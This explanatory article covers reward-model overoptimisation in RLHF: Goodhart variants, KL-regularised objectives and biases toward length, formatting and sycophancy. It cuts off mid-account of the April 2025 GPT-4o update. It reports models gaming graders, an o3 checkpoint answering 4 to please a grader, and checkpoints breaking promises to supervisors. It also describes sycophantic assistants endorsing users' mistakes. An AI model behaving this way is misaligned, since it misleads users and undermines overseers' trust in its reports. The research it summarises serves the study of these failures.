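# Why static learned reward models can be exploited during RLHF, and which dynamic or regularised alternatives have been proposed

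## How does RLHF use a learned reward model?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training a language model on people's judgements of its responses. Few people could write a formula for a helpful answer or a good summary, but most can read two answers and pick the better one. RLHF uses these choices to train a reward model, a second neural network that gives any response a numerical score, and then trains the language model to produce responses that score well. Researchers first applied the idea to simulated robots and Atari games. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) used it to build OpenAI's InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows written instructions, and many later chat assistants used the same method.

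The reward model's score is only an estimate of what people would choose. Developers usually train the reward model once, freeze it, and then keep training the language model to score higher. Past some point, the score keeps rising but the responses stop improving and eventually get worse.

### The pipeline on one prompt

GPT-3 learned to predict the next word of internet text, which is a different task from doing what a user asks, such as writing a short story about a bear who goes to the beach and befriends a seal (an example prompt from Ouyang et al.). The first step is therefore supervised fine-tuning, in which contractors write good responses by hand and the model trains to reproduce them. InstructGPT used about 13,000 prompts for this step. In reinforcement learning terms, the language model is a policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The fine-tuned model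 is the reference policy, and the later steps start from it.

The model then produces several bear stories of its own, and a contractor ranks them. Contractors ranked four to nine responses per prompt, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons. The comparisons covered about 33,000 prompts. To make the reward model, the developers took a fine-tuned language model and replaced its final layer, which outputs words, with one that outputs a single score for a given prompt and story.

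In the last step, policy optimisation, the policy produces a new story, the reward model scores it, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring stories more likely. InstructGPT used another 31,000 prompts in this step, with no human labels. The reward model is used so that people don't have to read these stories during training, but this also means that nobody notices when the scores go wrong.

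The scores are imperfect even before optimisation begins. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on the choices of four groups of contractors, the models predicted a fifth group's choices 69.6% of the time.

### From choices to scores

A ranking says which story is better and not by how much. The usual bridge from choices to scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the probability of a choice depend on the difference between two scores. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. Then

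P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If story A scores 1.5 and story B scores 0.5, the difference is 1 and the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 73%. A difference of 2 gives 88%, and equal scores give 50%.

Training minimises the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all comparisons. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the contractor chose A and 1.31 if the contractor chose B, so a comparison the model got wrong changes its scores more than one it got right.

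The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 give the same 73%, so no number of comparisons could distinguish the two versions of the reward model. More generally, *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy under the training objective below. A score therefore has no meaning on its own, and developers choose the zero point by convention. For InstructGPT, they used the average score of the contractors' own demonstrations.

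### The objective and its optimum

The policy could in principle chase the score anywhere. To hold it back, most RLHF objectives charge a price for moving away from the reference policy, and the unit of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. In words: take the responses that the current policy produces, ask how many times likelier each one is under the current policy than under the reference policy, and average the logarithm of that ratio. In symbols, with π for the current policy and π_ref for the reference policy,

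KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))], with y drawn from π.

Computing the divergence with natural logarithms gives a value in nats. Identical policies have a divergence of 0 nats. If the reference policy produces stories A and B equally often and the trained policy produces A 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.37 nats. The divergence is an average over the trained policy's responses, so it grows quickly when that policy favours text that the reference policy would almost never produce.

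The standard objective is to choose the policy that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where β sets the price. In practice the algorithm subtracts β times the log ratio from the score of each response. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, an earlier OpenAI project that trained models to summarise Reddit posts, give two reasons for the term. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of response, and it keeps the responses close to those the reward model saw in training. How well it does the second job is disputed.

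This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues set out:

π_β(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The policy π_β is the optimum because the objective can be rewritten as β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_β). The first term does not depend on π, the policy being trained, and the second is at most zero, which it reaches only when π equals π_β.

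The optimal policy reweights each of the reference policy's possible responses by an exponential of its score. Suppose stories A and B start out equally likely and A scores one point higher. The optimal policy then produces A 73% of the time with β = 1, 88% with β = 0.5, and more than 99.99% with β = 0.1. If the reward model overrates a bad story by one point, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of that story by e^(1/β), just as it would for a real one-point improvement.

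Experimenters often set β very low. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar et al., 2023) uses 0.01 in several runs. At that value, a one-point reward advantage multiplies a response's odds by e^100 under the optimal policy. A training run of a few thousand steps almost certainly stops far short of that optimum, so the length of training matters as well as β.

### PPO and best-of-n

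Nobody can compute the optimal policy directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. Developers instead approach it step by step. The classic algorithm for this is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) developed for simulated robots and video games in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. In each round of RLHF, the current policy responds to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores the responses. Another network, the value function, predicts the reward, and the difference between actual and predicted reward is the advantage. The algorithm then makes several passes over the batch, raising the probability of tokens (the word fragments that the model outputs) with positive advantage and lowering the others. Repeated passes over the same data can badly degrade a policy, so PPO clips the update. Once a token's probability has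 moved by a set fraction from its value at the start of the round, typically 20%, moving it further in the favoured direction no longer improves the objective. The updated policy then responds to the next batch of prompts. Schulman and colleagues tested PPO on seven simulated robotics tasks, using a scale where a random policy scored 0 and the best result scored 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping at 20% and −0.39 with no clipping or penalty, though a single task accounted for the negative figure.

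Clipping limits how far the policy moves from its own recent version in one round, but many small, clipped steps can still take it far from the reference policy. The KL term measures that distance over the whole run.

A simpler method leaves the policy's weights alone. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest score. This too puts pressure on the reward model, since a larger n gives more chances to find a response that it overrates. The customary formula for how far best-of-n moves the distribution is

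KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula can be derived by ranking all possible responses from lowest to highest score and letting u be a response's position, from 0 to 1. Choosing the best of n multiplies the probability of a response at position u by n · u^(n−1), and the formula is the average logarithm of that factor over the chosen responses. It gives 0.64 nats for n = 4, 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10 nats for n = 60,000. Reaching larger distances this way takes much more computation. Coste and colleagues used about 700 hours of GPU time to generate and score 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which took them to 8.4 nats.

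The formula is an upper bound. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* and give an example where the formula is far too high. If there are only two possible responses, both equally likely, the true divergence can never exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is close to exact when each response is so improbable that the same text rarely appears twice among the n samples, which is true of bear stories but not of answers to yes-or-no questions.

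### What "static" means

A static reward model stays frozen while the policy trains against it, but the responses it has to score change. Most of the comparisons used to train InstructGPT's reward model involved text from supervised policies. After many rounds of PPO, the policy produces text that those supervised policies would rarely have produced, so the reward model has to score responses unlike those it learned from. This is called distribution shift, and nothing in the training loop corrects the reward model when it scores these responses badly.

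The reward model does not have to stay frozen throughout training. Both OpenAI projects describe a repeatable process of collecting new comparisons on the current policy's responses, retraining the reward model, and optimising again. Stiennon and colleagues alternated between sending large batches of comparisons to their labelers and retraining on everything collected so far. Even then, the reward model is static within each round, and a round can be long enough for the policy to exploit the model's errors.

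In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) use "overoptimisation" to describe training too hard against a static learned reward model. It begins when the proxy reward, which is the score being optimised, is still rising but the true reward has started to fall. Reward hacking is behaviour that earns the policy reward in a way its designers would not endorse, such as padding the bear story because the reward model favours length. The two often occur together, but a policy can pad its stories while they still improve overall, and average quality can fall without any trick that an observer could name.

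Overoptimisation differs from ordinary overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on fresh examples of the same task. As Lambert explains in *Lecture 9* of a course on RLHF, an overoptimised policy really has improved at the proxy task, and its scores stay high on fresh prompts too. Exposing the problem therefore requires a different judge, not more held-out prompts scored by the same reward model. The problem can arise even with ROUGE, an older metric that counts word overlaps between a summary and a human-written one. ROUGE has no learned parameters and cannot overfit, yet Stiennon and colleagues found that selecting summaries for high ROUGE soon stopped improving them, as judged by human readers. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) also reports that a reward model's accuracy on comparisons like its training data does not by itself predict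 how well a policy trains against it.

### Proxy and gold rewards

People are the natural second judge of a policy's outputs, after the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues had people compare summaries from policies at several strengths of optimisation. Fitting a curve of quality against optimisation strength this way quickly becomes expensive, because it needs many points, and each point needs many labels to detect the small differences between neighbouring policies.

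Gao and colleagues used the 6-billion-parameter InstructGPT reward model in place of human annotators and treated its score as the true, or "gold", reward. They used this gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They trained the policy only against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model at every stage. Coste and colleagues kept this design but added noise, flipping a quarter of the labels in some experiments, because human annotators typically agree with one another only 60 to 75% of the time.

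Using a gold model in place of human raters makes controlled experiments affordable, but it can't reveal weaknesses that the gold and proxy models share, because these produce no gap between the two models' scores. Both are fine-tuned language models, and in the original experiments both came from the GPT-3 family. Gold-model experiments are therefore better evidence for comparing how long methods resist exploitation than for predicting when real users would notice a decline.

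### Where learned reward models remain in use

As of 2026, a learned reward model is one of several sources of reward. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer, and training on such checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons on post-training, advises developers to make tasks checkable whenever they can, but says that open-ended helpfulness mostly cannot be checked. Recent models combine the two sources. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), an NVIDIA technical report, describes a single training stage that sends each sample to either a verifier or a reward model, depending on the task. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes the same division.

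Some newer learned reward models, which developers call generative reward models, write an analysis before giving a score. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA trained a 235-billion-parameter language model to compare two responses, reason in writing about their strengths and weaknesses, and then score them.

Another option is a rubric, a list of explicit criteria that a language model marks one by one. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that rubrics extend training to open-ended tasks but make it depend heavily on the quality of the marking model. A fixed language model that marks against a rubric is still a static learned scorer. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes training on verifiable or rubric-graded rewards as now standard, and its own runs use no KL penalty. Program-checked rewards can also be exploited, and Lambert points to models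 that game graders and test harnesses instead of solving the task.

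## Why does optimising a fixed reward model find its errors?

A reward model can be wrong about a small share of responses and still be a good guide to the rest. Optimisation makes those errors matter because it searches for high scores, and a response can score highly either because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial forms, and Gao and colleagues apply all four to reward models.

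### Selection on noise

Suppose the proxy reward equals the true reward plus random error that has nothing to do with quality. The responses at the top of the ranking will then tend to be both good and lucky, so their scores overstate their worth. This is regressional Goodhart. Write X for the true reward, Z for the noise and S = X + Z for the proxy reward. The expected true reward of a response that scores s is

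E[X | S = s] = E[X] + (s − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

The final fraction is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in quality. The formula is exact if X and Z are independent and normally distributed. Gao and colleagues prove that it also holds approximately for other noise if X is normal and the noise stays within a narrow range.

If the true reward and the noise both have mean 0 and variance 1, the fraction is one half, so a response that scores 4 has a true reward of 2 on average. A true reward of 2 with noise of 2 has about 55 times the probability density of a true reward of 4 with no noise, because one extreme value is much rarer than two moderate ones. If the noise had a variance of 3, the average true reward for the same score would be only 1.

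Best-of-n sampling shows the same pattern. With equal variances, the best of four responses has an average score of 1.46 and an average true reward of 0.73, while the best of 1,000 averages 4.58 and 2.29. Both the true reward and the gap between it and the score roughly triple.

The fraction can never be negative, so under these assumptions a higher score always means a better response on average. Noise therefore reduces the gain from optimisation but does not make the policy worse. However, Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward fall. They conclude that either the noise violated their assumptions, as heavy-tailed errors would, or something other than noise contributed to the fall.

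### Extrapolation beyond the training data

Extremal Goodhart happens when distribution shift takes the policy's responses outside the range where the proxy was accurate. In an example from Gao and colleagues, a reward model trained on comparisons where longer answers were always better may learn that longer is better without limit.

As an invented example of how this makes true quality fall, suppose the answers in the training data run from 100 to 300 words, true quality peaks at 400 words, and the reward model has fitted a straight line relating length to quality.

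| Length in words | True quality | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 200 | 1.50 | 1.38 |
| 300 | 1.88 | 1.88 |
| 400 | 2.00 | 2.38 |
| 600 | 1.50 | 3.38 |
| 800 | 0.00 | 4.38 |

This reward model correctly ranks every pair of lengths between 100 and 300 words, so a test on held-out comparisons in that range would find no errors. The policy's first moves towards longer answers also improve quality. Past 400 words, further lengthening raises the score but lowers the quality.

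The error here depends on the feature that the policy is changing, so unlike independent noise, it changes systematically as the policy changes that feature. A real reward model is a neural network and need not fit a straight line, but the comparisons don't directly constrain its scores for 800-word answers. Several reward models trained on the same data may well disagree on those answers.

Gao and colleagues expect extrapolation to be the main cause of the fall in their gold rewards, but they did not run an experiment to separate it from the other mechanisms. They do report that optimised policies in other InstructGPT experiments wrote very long answers when short ones would have been better.

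### Features that correlate with quality

In the table, extra length helped up to a point, but it might instead never help. Perhaps informative answers tend to be long because they have more to convey, and people choose them for the information. The reward model may still learn to give longer answers higher scores, since length is easy to detect and predicts which answer people choose. A policy trained on those scores can then pad its answers without adding information. This is causal Goodhart, in which the feature and the quality share a cause, so changing the feature does not change the quality.

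*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), treats this as the most common form of reward hacking. According to the survey, a reward model compresses many criteria into a single number, which captures easily measured traits such as length and deferential formatting better than it captures sound reasoning. These traits are also easier for a policy to produce.

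A trait can spread even if the reward model gives it no weight. The reason is a result from evolutionary biology, the Price equation. Suppose an update multiplies the probability of each response y by a factor w(y). The average of any trait t then changes by the covariance of the two:

new average of t − old average of t = Cov(w, t).

If half the responses are long, and the update multiplies the probability of each long response by 1.2 and of each short one by 0.8, the share of long responses rises from 50% to 60%. This increase of 0.1 equals the covariance between being long and the multiplier, whatever the reason the long responses gained. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this with a small simulated policy whose reward depended only on the quality of its actions. A trait that correlated positively with quality became more common during training, and one that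 correlated negatively became less common. A trait absent from all the actions could not spread.

A correlation between length and quality is harmless while the reward model scores quality itself, because the policy gains nothing by adding length alone. It becomes a problem when the reward model also scores length. Gao and colleagues expect the causal form to look much like noise in their experiments, with quality improving less than the score suggests. Someone who saw only the two reward curves could not tell padding from random error, although better training comparisons are an obvious remedy for padding and not for random error.

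### A policy that models its grader

The policy can find these errors by trial and error, without representing the reward model in any way. Adversarial Goodhart is a different case, in which the policy actively manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this, and warned that the trends they measured might break down once models could.

Some later models adapt their behaviour to what they expect a grader to reward. The grader may be a reward model, a scoring script or a monitor. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. In one of their examples, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of metadata described a grader that rewarded even ones. The model, a version of OpenAI's o3 from partway through training, reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

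Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking. A model can hack its reward by skipping difficult tests out of learned habit, with no representation of a grader, while a reward-seeking model behaves well as long as the grader rewards the right things. Reward-seeking is therefore hard to measure, because serving the grader and serving the user usually produce the same response.

Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research therefore changed the model's beliefs about the grader. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbooks describing a grader that favoured one coding style and users who favoured the opposite style. They trained a second copy on documents with these preferences swapped. If the first copy then used its grader's preferred style 80% of the time and the second copy used that same style 30% of the time, the gap in the grader's favour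 would be 50 percentage points. The documents gave users the opposite preference because a model that learned only the grader's preference might assume that users shared it.

The researchers applied this to four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused o3 training run with no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones, whether the opposing party was users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. Gaps between parties other than the grader changed little.

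The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports a larger effect on honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, and then needed the tool to finish its task. The late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time after training on documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, but only 9% of the time when the documents swapped those preferences. The early checkpoint broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

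To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained one version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right party, but the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four evaluations. The method also found a larger average gap in a gpt-oss-120b model that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had independently trained to hack its rewards (86 points, against 33 for the original model).

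This is decent evidence that reinforcement learning increased reward-seeking in one training run, but the increase was clear on some evaluations and doubtful on others, and it may not occur in other runs. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the result on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and did not find the effect. Perhaps the effect requires more reinforcement learning than Olmo received, but that is a guess.

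The connection to learned reward models is also indirect, since the o3 experiments used an automated code grader. If the tendency carries over to RLHF, a policy might infer a reward model's likely weaknesses from general knowledge of how people judge text, without first finding each one by chance.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a mathematical framework for why traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking. If 1,000 updates are spread over 100 environments, a trick that works in only one of them is reinforced by about 10 updates, whereas working out what the grader rewards can be reinforced by all 1,000. In a toy model from the blog post *Physics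 of RL*, enough diversity lets reward-seeking dominate even when it starts out very rare. If this is right, adding more kinds of tasks would suppress narrow exploits but encourage reward-seeking, the most general one.

### How rarely is a proxy unhackable?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) prove in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that hardly any imperfect proxies are safe to optimise, under a strict definition of safety. They call a proxy hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward, and unhackable if no such pair of policies exists.

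Even a proxy that ranks every response correctly can give a higher score to a worse policy. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, with true rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and proxy rewards of 0, 1.8 and 2. A policy that gives the worst answer 40% of the time and the best answer 60% of the time averages 1.2 on both rewards. Switching to a policy that always gives the middle answer raises the proxy reward to 1.8 but lowers the true reward to 1.

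The theorem assumes a fixed environment and a set of policies that allows every small adjustment of the probabilities, as the set of all probability distributions over responses does. An unhackable proxy must then rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, unless the proxy or the true reward gives every policy the same value. Apart from these constant cases, the only unhackable proxies in the example with three answers are the true reward multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant.

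The proof uses the fact that expected reward is a weighted average, so it changes linearly with the probabilities. If two linear functions do not increase in the same direction, some direction raises one and lowers the other. The result depends on having a continuum of policies. But Skalse and colleagues show that for any finite set of policies that differ in behaviour, there are non-trivial unhackable proxies that rank the policies differently from the true reward.

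Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, rightly call the condition very restrictive. This is partly because, under the definition, a single bad pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if no training run would move from one to the other. The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee for imperfect reward models, but it can't be used to predict whether or when quality will fall in a given run.

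### Proxies that omit something

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, do predict a fall in true utility, but under stronger assumptions. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but the attributes compete for limited resources. The proxy covers only some of these attributes, so an optimiser that raises the proxy as far as it can eventually takes resources from all the others.

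Suppose a response has a fixed budget of 10 units of effort, divided between detail d and accuracy a. Its true value is log d + log a, but the reward model scores only detail. At d = 2 and a = 8, the true value is 2.77. As optimisation shifts effort towards detail, the true value rises to a peak of 3.22 at d = a = 5. It then falls to 2.20 at d = 9 and −2.30 at d = 9.99, and keeps falling without limit as accuracy approaches zero.

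Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give necessary and sufficient conditions for this kind of unlimited loss. Roughly, pushing the omitted attributes to their minimum must do more harm than any gain in the rewarded attributes could offset. Gao and colleagues note that the result does not depend on the optimisation method, and that the curves in the 2020 paper's toy environments look very similar to their own.

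How well the theorem describes RLHF depends mainly on whether the omitted qualities compete with the rewarded ones. If checking facts also makes an answer more detailed, optimising for detail may improve accuracy for a long time. Competition is more plausible late in training, once the policy has made the improvements that serve both. A learned reward model also rarely ignores a quality completely. Finally, the theorem describes a limit, and developers don't optimise forever, so real training runs may stop well short of it.

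### What freezing adds

The same paper shows that a person can reach better outcomes by updating the proxy over time. A static reward model prevents such updates and limits training to a fixed amount of information about people's preferences.

Aouad and colleagues put a number on that second cost in a simplified model. They treat the true rewards of different responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and suppose that any given response is a candidate answer to a prompt with probability p. With M comparisons and a policy that moves at most K nats from its starting point, the expected gain in true reward cannot exceed

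σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

With 100,000 comparisons and p = 0.001, the logarithm is 5.3. Moving the policy further than 5.3 nats cannot raise the bound, which stays at 3.3 standard deviations. Four times as many comparisons would raise it only to 3.7. The bound holds for any method of using the data, because in this model comparisons give no information about uncompared responses. Real reward models do generalise between similar responses, so the exact figures mean little, but a formula of this form closely fitted the paper's experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The bound limits the gain but does not itself imply that the gain will fall.

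The more direct problem with freezing the reward model is that its errors remain after the policy has started exploiting them. Suppose one type of bad response makes up 1 in 100,000 of the reference policy's outputs. A dataset of 100,000 comparisons contains 200,000 responses, so about two will be of this type, too few for the reward model to learn much about it. If the reward model mistakenly scores this type 1.5 points above everything else, and β, the weight on the KL penalty, is 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the type by e^15, or about 3.3 million. The type then makes up 97% of the output.

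By then the error would be easy to catch by having people compare new responses, but nobody collects those comparisons when the reward model is static. Among 1,000 pairs of responses from the trained policy, about 58 would include one response of the bad type and one of another type, whereas two of the original 100,000 pairs did.

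## What do the exploits look like in language models?

New human comparisons expose a policy's bad responses only if the people comparing the responses can tell that they are bad. Most readers can spot padding, but they may not notice that a confident wrong answer rests on an invented statistic.

### Reward-model error and human error

Write p for the reward model's score, h for the score that would match the judges' actual choices, and q for the response's true quality. The error in the score then has two parts:

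p − q = (p − h) + (h − q).

The term p − h is reward-model error, where the model mispredicts what people would choose. The term h − q is human error, where people choose badly, and it remains even if the model predicts their choices perfectly.

Suppose a padded answer deserves a score of 1 and judges would give it 1, but the reward model gives it 3. Retraining on new labels from those judges should lower the score. Now suppose an answer with an invented statistic deserves 0, but hurried judges and the reward model both give it 3. The same judges will give it 3 again, so retraining on their labels won't correct the score. Fixing that requires judges with more time, knowledge or help, or an independent check of the answer.

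Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their study does not capture human error. It treats the gold model's labels as true by definition, so h and q are the same. Measuring human error requires a separate standard, such as an answer key, and one may not exist for matters of taste.

### Length

Early RLHF researchers noticed that policies wrote longer responses after training, but mostly treated this as a side effect of PPO. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the reward gain came from length. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on human choices between answers to general questions (WebGPT), upvotes on technical answers (Stack) and machine-generated comparisons of chat responses (RLCD). They grouped responses into 20-token length bands and compared rewards before and after PPO within each band.

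| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain within length bands | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the gain came from writing longer answers. Stack responses started close to the length limit, so they had less room to grow.

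The last row comes from policies trained on a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. Simulated annotators built from OpenAI models favoured these policies about as often as the ones trained on a learned reward. Any preference the annotators have for length can't fully explain this result, because picking the longest of eight responses from the WebGPT starting model gave longer text than the length-only policy (141 tokens against 118) but won only 48% of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy had to lengthen its answers with more descriptive text.

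Optimisation can turn a weak preference for longer answers into a strong tendency to produce them, even without reward-model error. In the WebGPT data, people chose the longer answer only 55.7% of the time, while the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length among responses to the same prompt. This difference is not necessarily an error, because a reward model that correctly learned only this preference would still score the longer answer higher every time, by about 0.23 points. With the experiment's KL weight of 0.04, the optimal policy would multiply the longer answer's odds by about 300.

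The training comparisons show the reward model's mispredictions more directly. When it was confidently wrong about which answer people had chosen, it had usually favoured the longer one.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, separated the two errors by showing people and models the same pairs. They used a language model to exaggerate one feature of a response (length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user or vagueness) and then to rewrite the result without it. Both versions had therefore been rewritten, and they differed mainly in that feature. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the majority choice counted as the human judgement.

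The four reward models tested disagreed with human choices on 39.4% of pairs overall. Disagreement exceeded 50% on jargon and vagueness and was substantial on length. Averaged over the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was −0.12 for humans and +0.36 for the reward models. Noisy human labels could weaken a positive correlation but would not normally turn it negative.

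This is good evidence that the reward models score jargon and vagueness wrongly, and reasonable evidence that they do the same for length. New human labels on such pairs should help. All four reward models were trained on the same preference dataset, which may be why they shared these errors, and shared errors are a problem for ensembles.

### Lists, bold type and emojis

People's own choices explain more of the bias towards formatting. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) examined about 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two anonymous models. Users tended to choose answers with more bold type, lists and exclamation marks. The answers also differed in content, so this does not prove that formatting caused the choices.

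Zhang and colleagues took responses that contained bold type, lists or emojis, removed that formatting, and had automated judges compare the two versions, using 200 pairs for each type of formatting. An unbiased judge should have picked the formatted version about half the time. GPT-4 Turbo picked it 89.5% of the time for bold type, 76% for lists and 87% for emojis. One widely used reward model picked it 95.5% of the time for bold type but only 15% for emojis.

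Very little data can create such a bias. The researchers removed every response with bold type or lists from a preference dataset, leaving about 72,000 pairs, and then added pairs in which the formatted version always won. Adding about 500 list pairs, or 0.7% of the data, raised the reward model's preference for lists from 51% to 77.5%. The same share of bold-type pairs raised its preference for bold type from 57.5% to 88%.

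Training a policy against the biased reward models amplified the bias towards extra formatting. Zhang and colleagues compared PPO with two forms of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Offline DPO used one fixed batch of responses, while iterative DPO generated new responses each round for the reward model to label. After one round with 20,000 prompts, iterative DPO had produced about as much extra formatting as offline DPO with 60,000, and further rounds added more. PPO also ended with more formatting than offline DPO. A policy that keeps generating new responses has more chances to be rewarded for extra formatting.

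In the 2025 comparison by Bharadwaj and colleagues, models favoured the list version 89.5% of the time, but the reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of pairs. Reward models therefore mostly predict people's judgements of lists correctly, and new labels from similar people would preserve the preference for lists. Neither study measured whether the lists help readers, so it is unclear whether this preference is a human error. Emojis are a clearer case of misprediction, at least when GPT-4 is the judge, because Zhang and colleagues found no such preference for emojis among people.

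### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found it in all five assistants tested, which came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2.

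To look for a cause, the researchers had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's preference data on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs. They then fitted a model to predict people's choices from these features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, although no single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen.

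In another experiment, Sharma and colleagues wrote short corrections to 266 common misconceptions, then generated longer corrections with explanations and persuasive, sycophantic responses that endorsed the mistake. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic response above the short correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction highest, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic response above the explained correction 45% of the time.

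Crowd workers compared the sycophantic responses only with the explained corrections. They did not hold the misconceptions and had no internet access. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. New labels could therefore help with easy falsehoods, where people recognise the truth, but would do less for hard ones. The 95% figure can't be divided between the two kinds of error, because people never judged the pairs behind it.

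It is also unclear how much sycophancy comes from optimising the reward model. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 gave more biased feedback and repeated users' mistakes more often, but it was already sycophantic at the start. Choosing the best of up to 32 responses with the same reward model made two of the three measured forms of sycophancy less common.

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 checkpoints from five families of open models. The tendency to drop a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from base models but present in every post-trained one. Post-training includes supervised fine-tuning, so this result alone does not show that the reward model contributed. When the objection named an alternative answer, most post-trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held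 ones.

In the pairs from Bharadwaj and colleagues, people chose the sycophantic version about half the time, and language models acting as judges chose it 75 to 85% of the time. Replacing human labels with labels from these judges would add reward-model error. The trained reward models chose sycophantic versions about as often as people did, but often on different pairs.

Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) reviewed the field in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* and concluded that current research does not evaluate how people perceive the responses that researchers call sycophantic.

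### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into the problem in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update that made ChatGPT's GPT-4o model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

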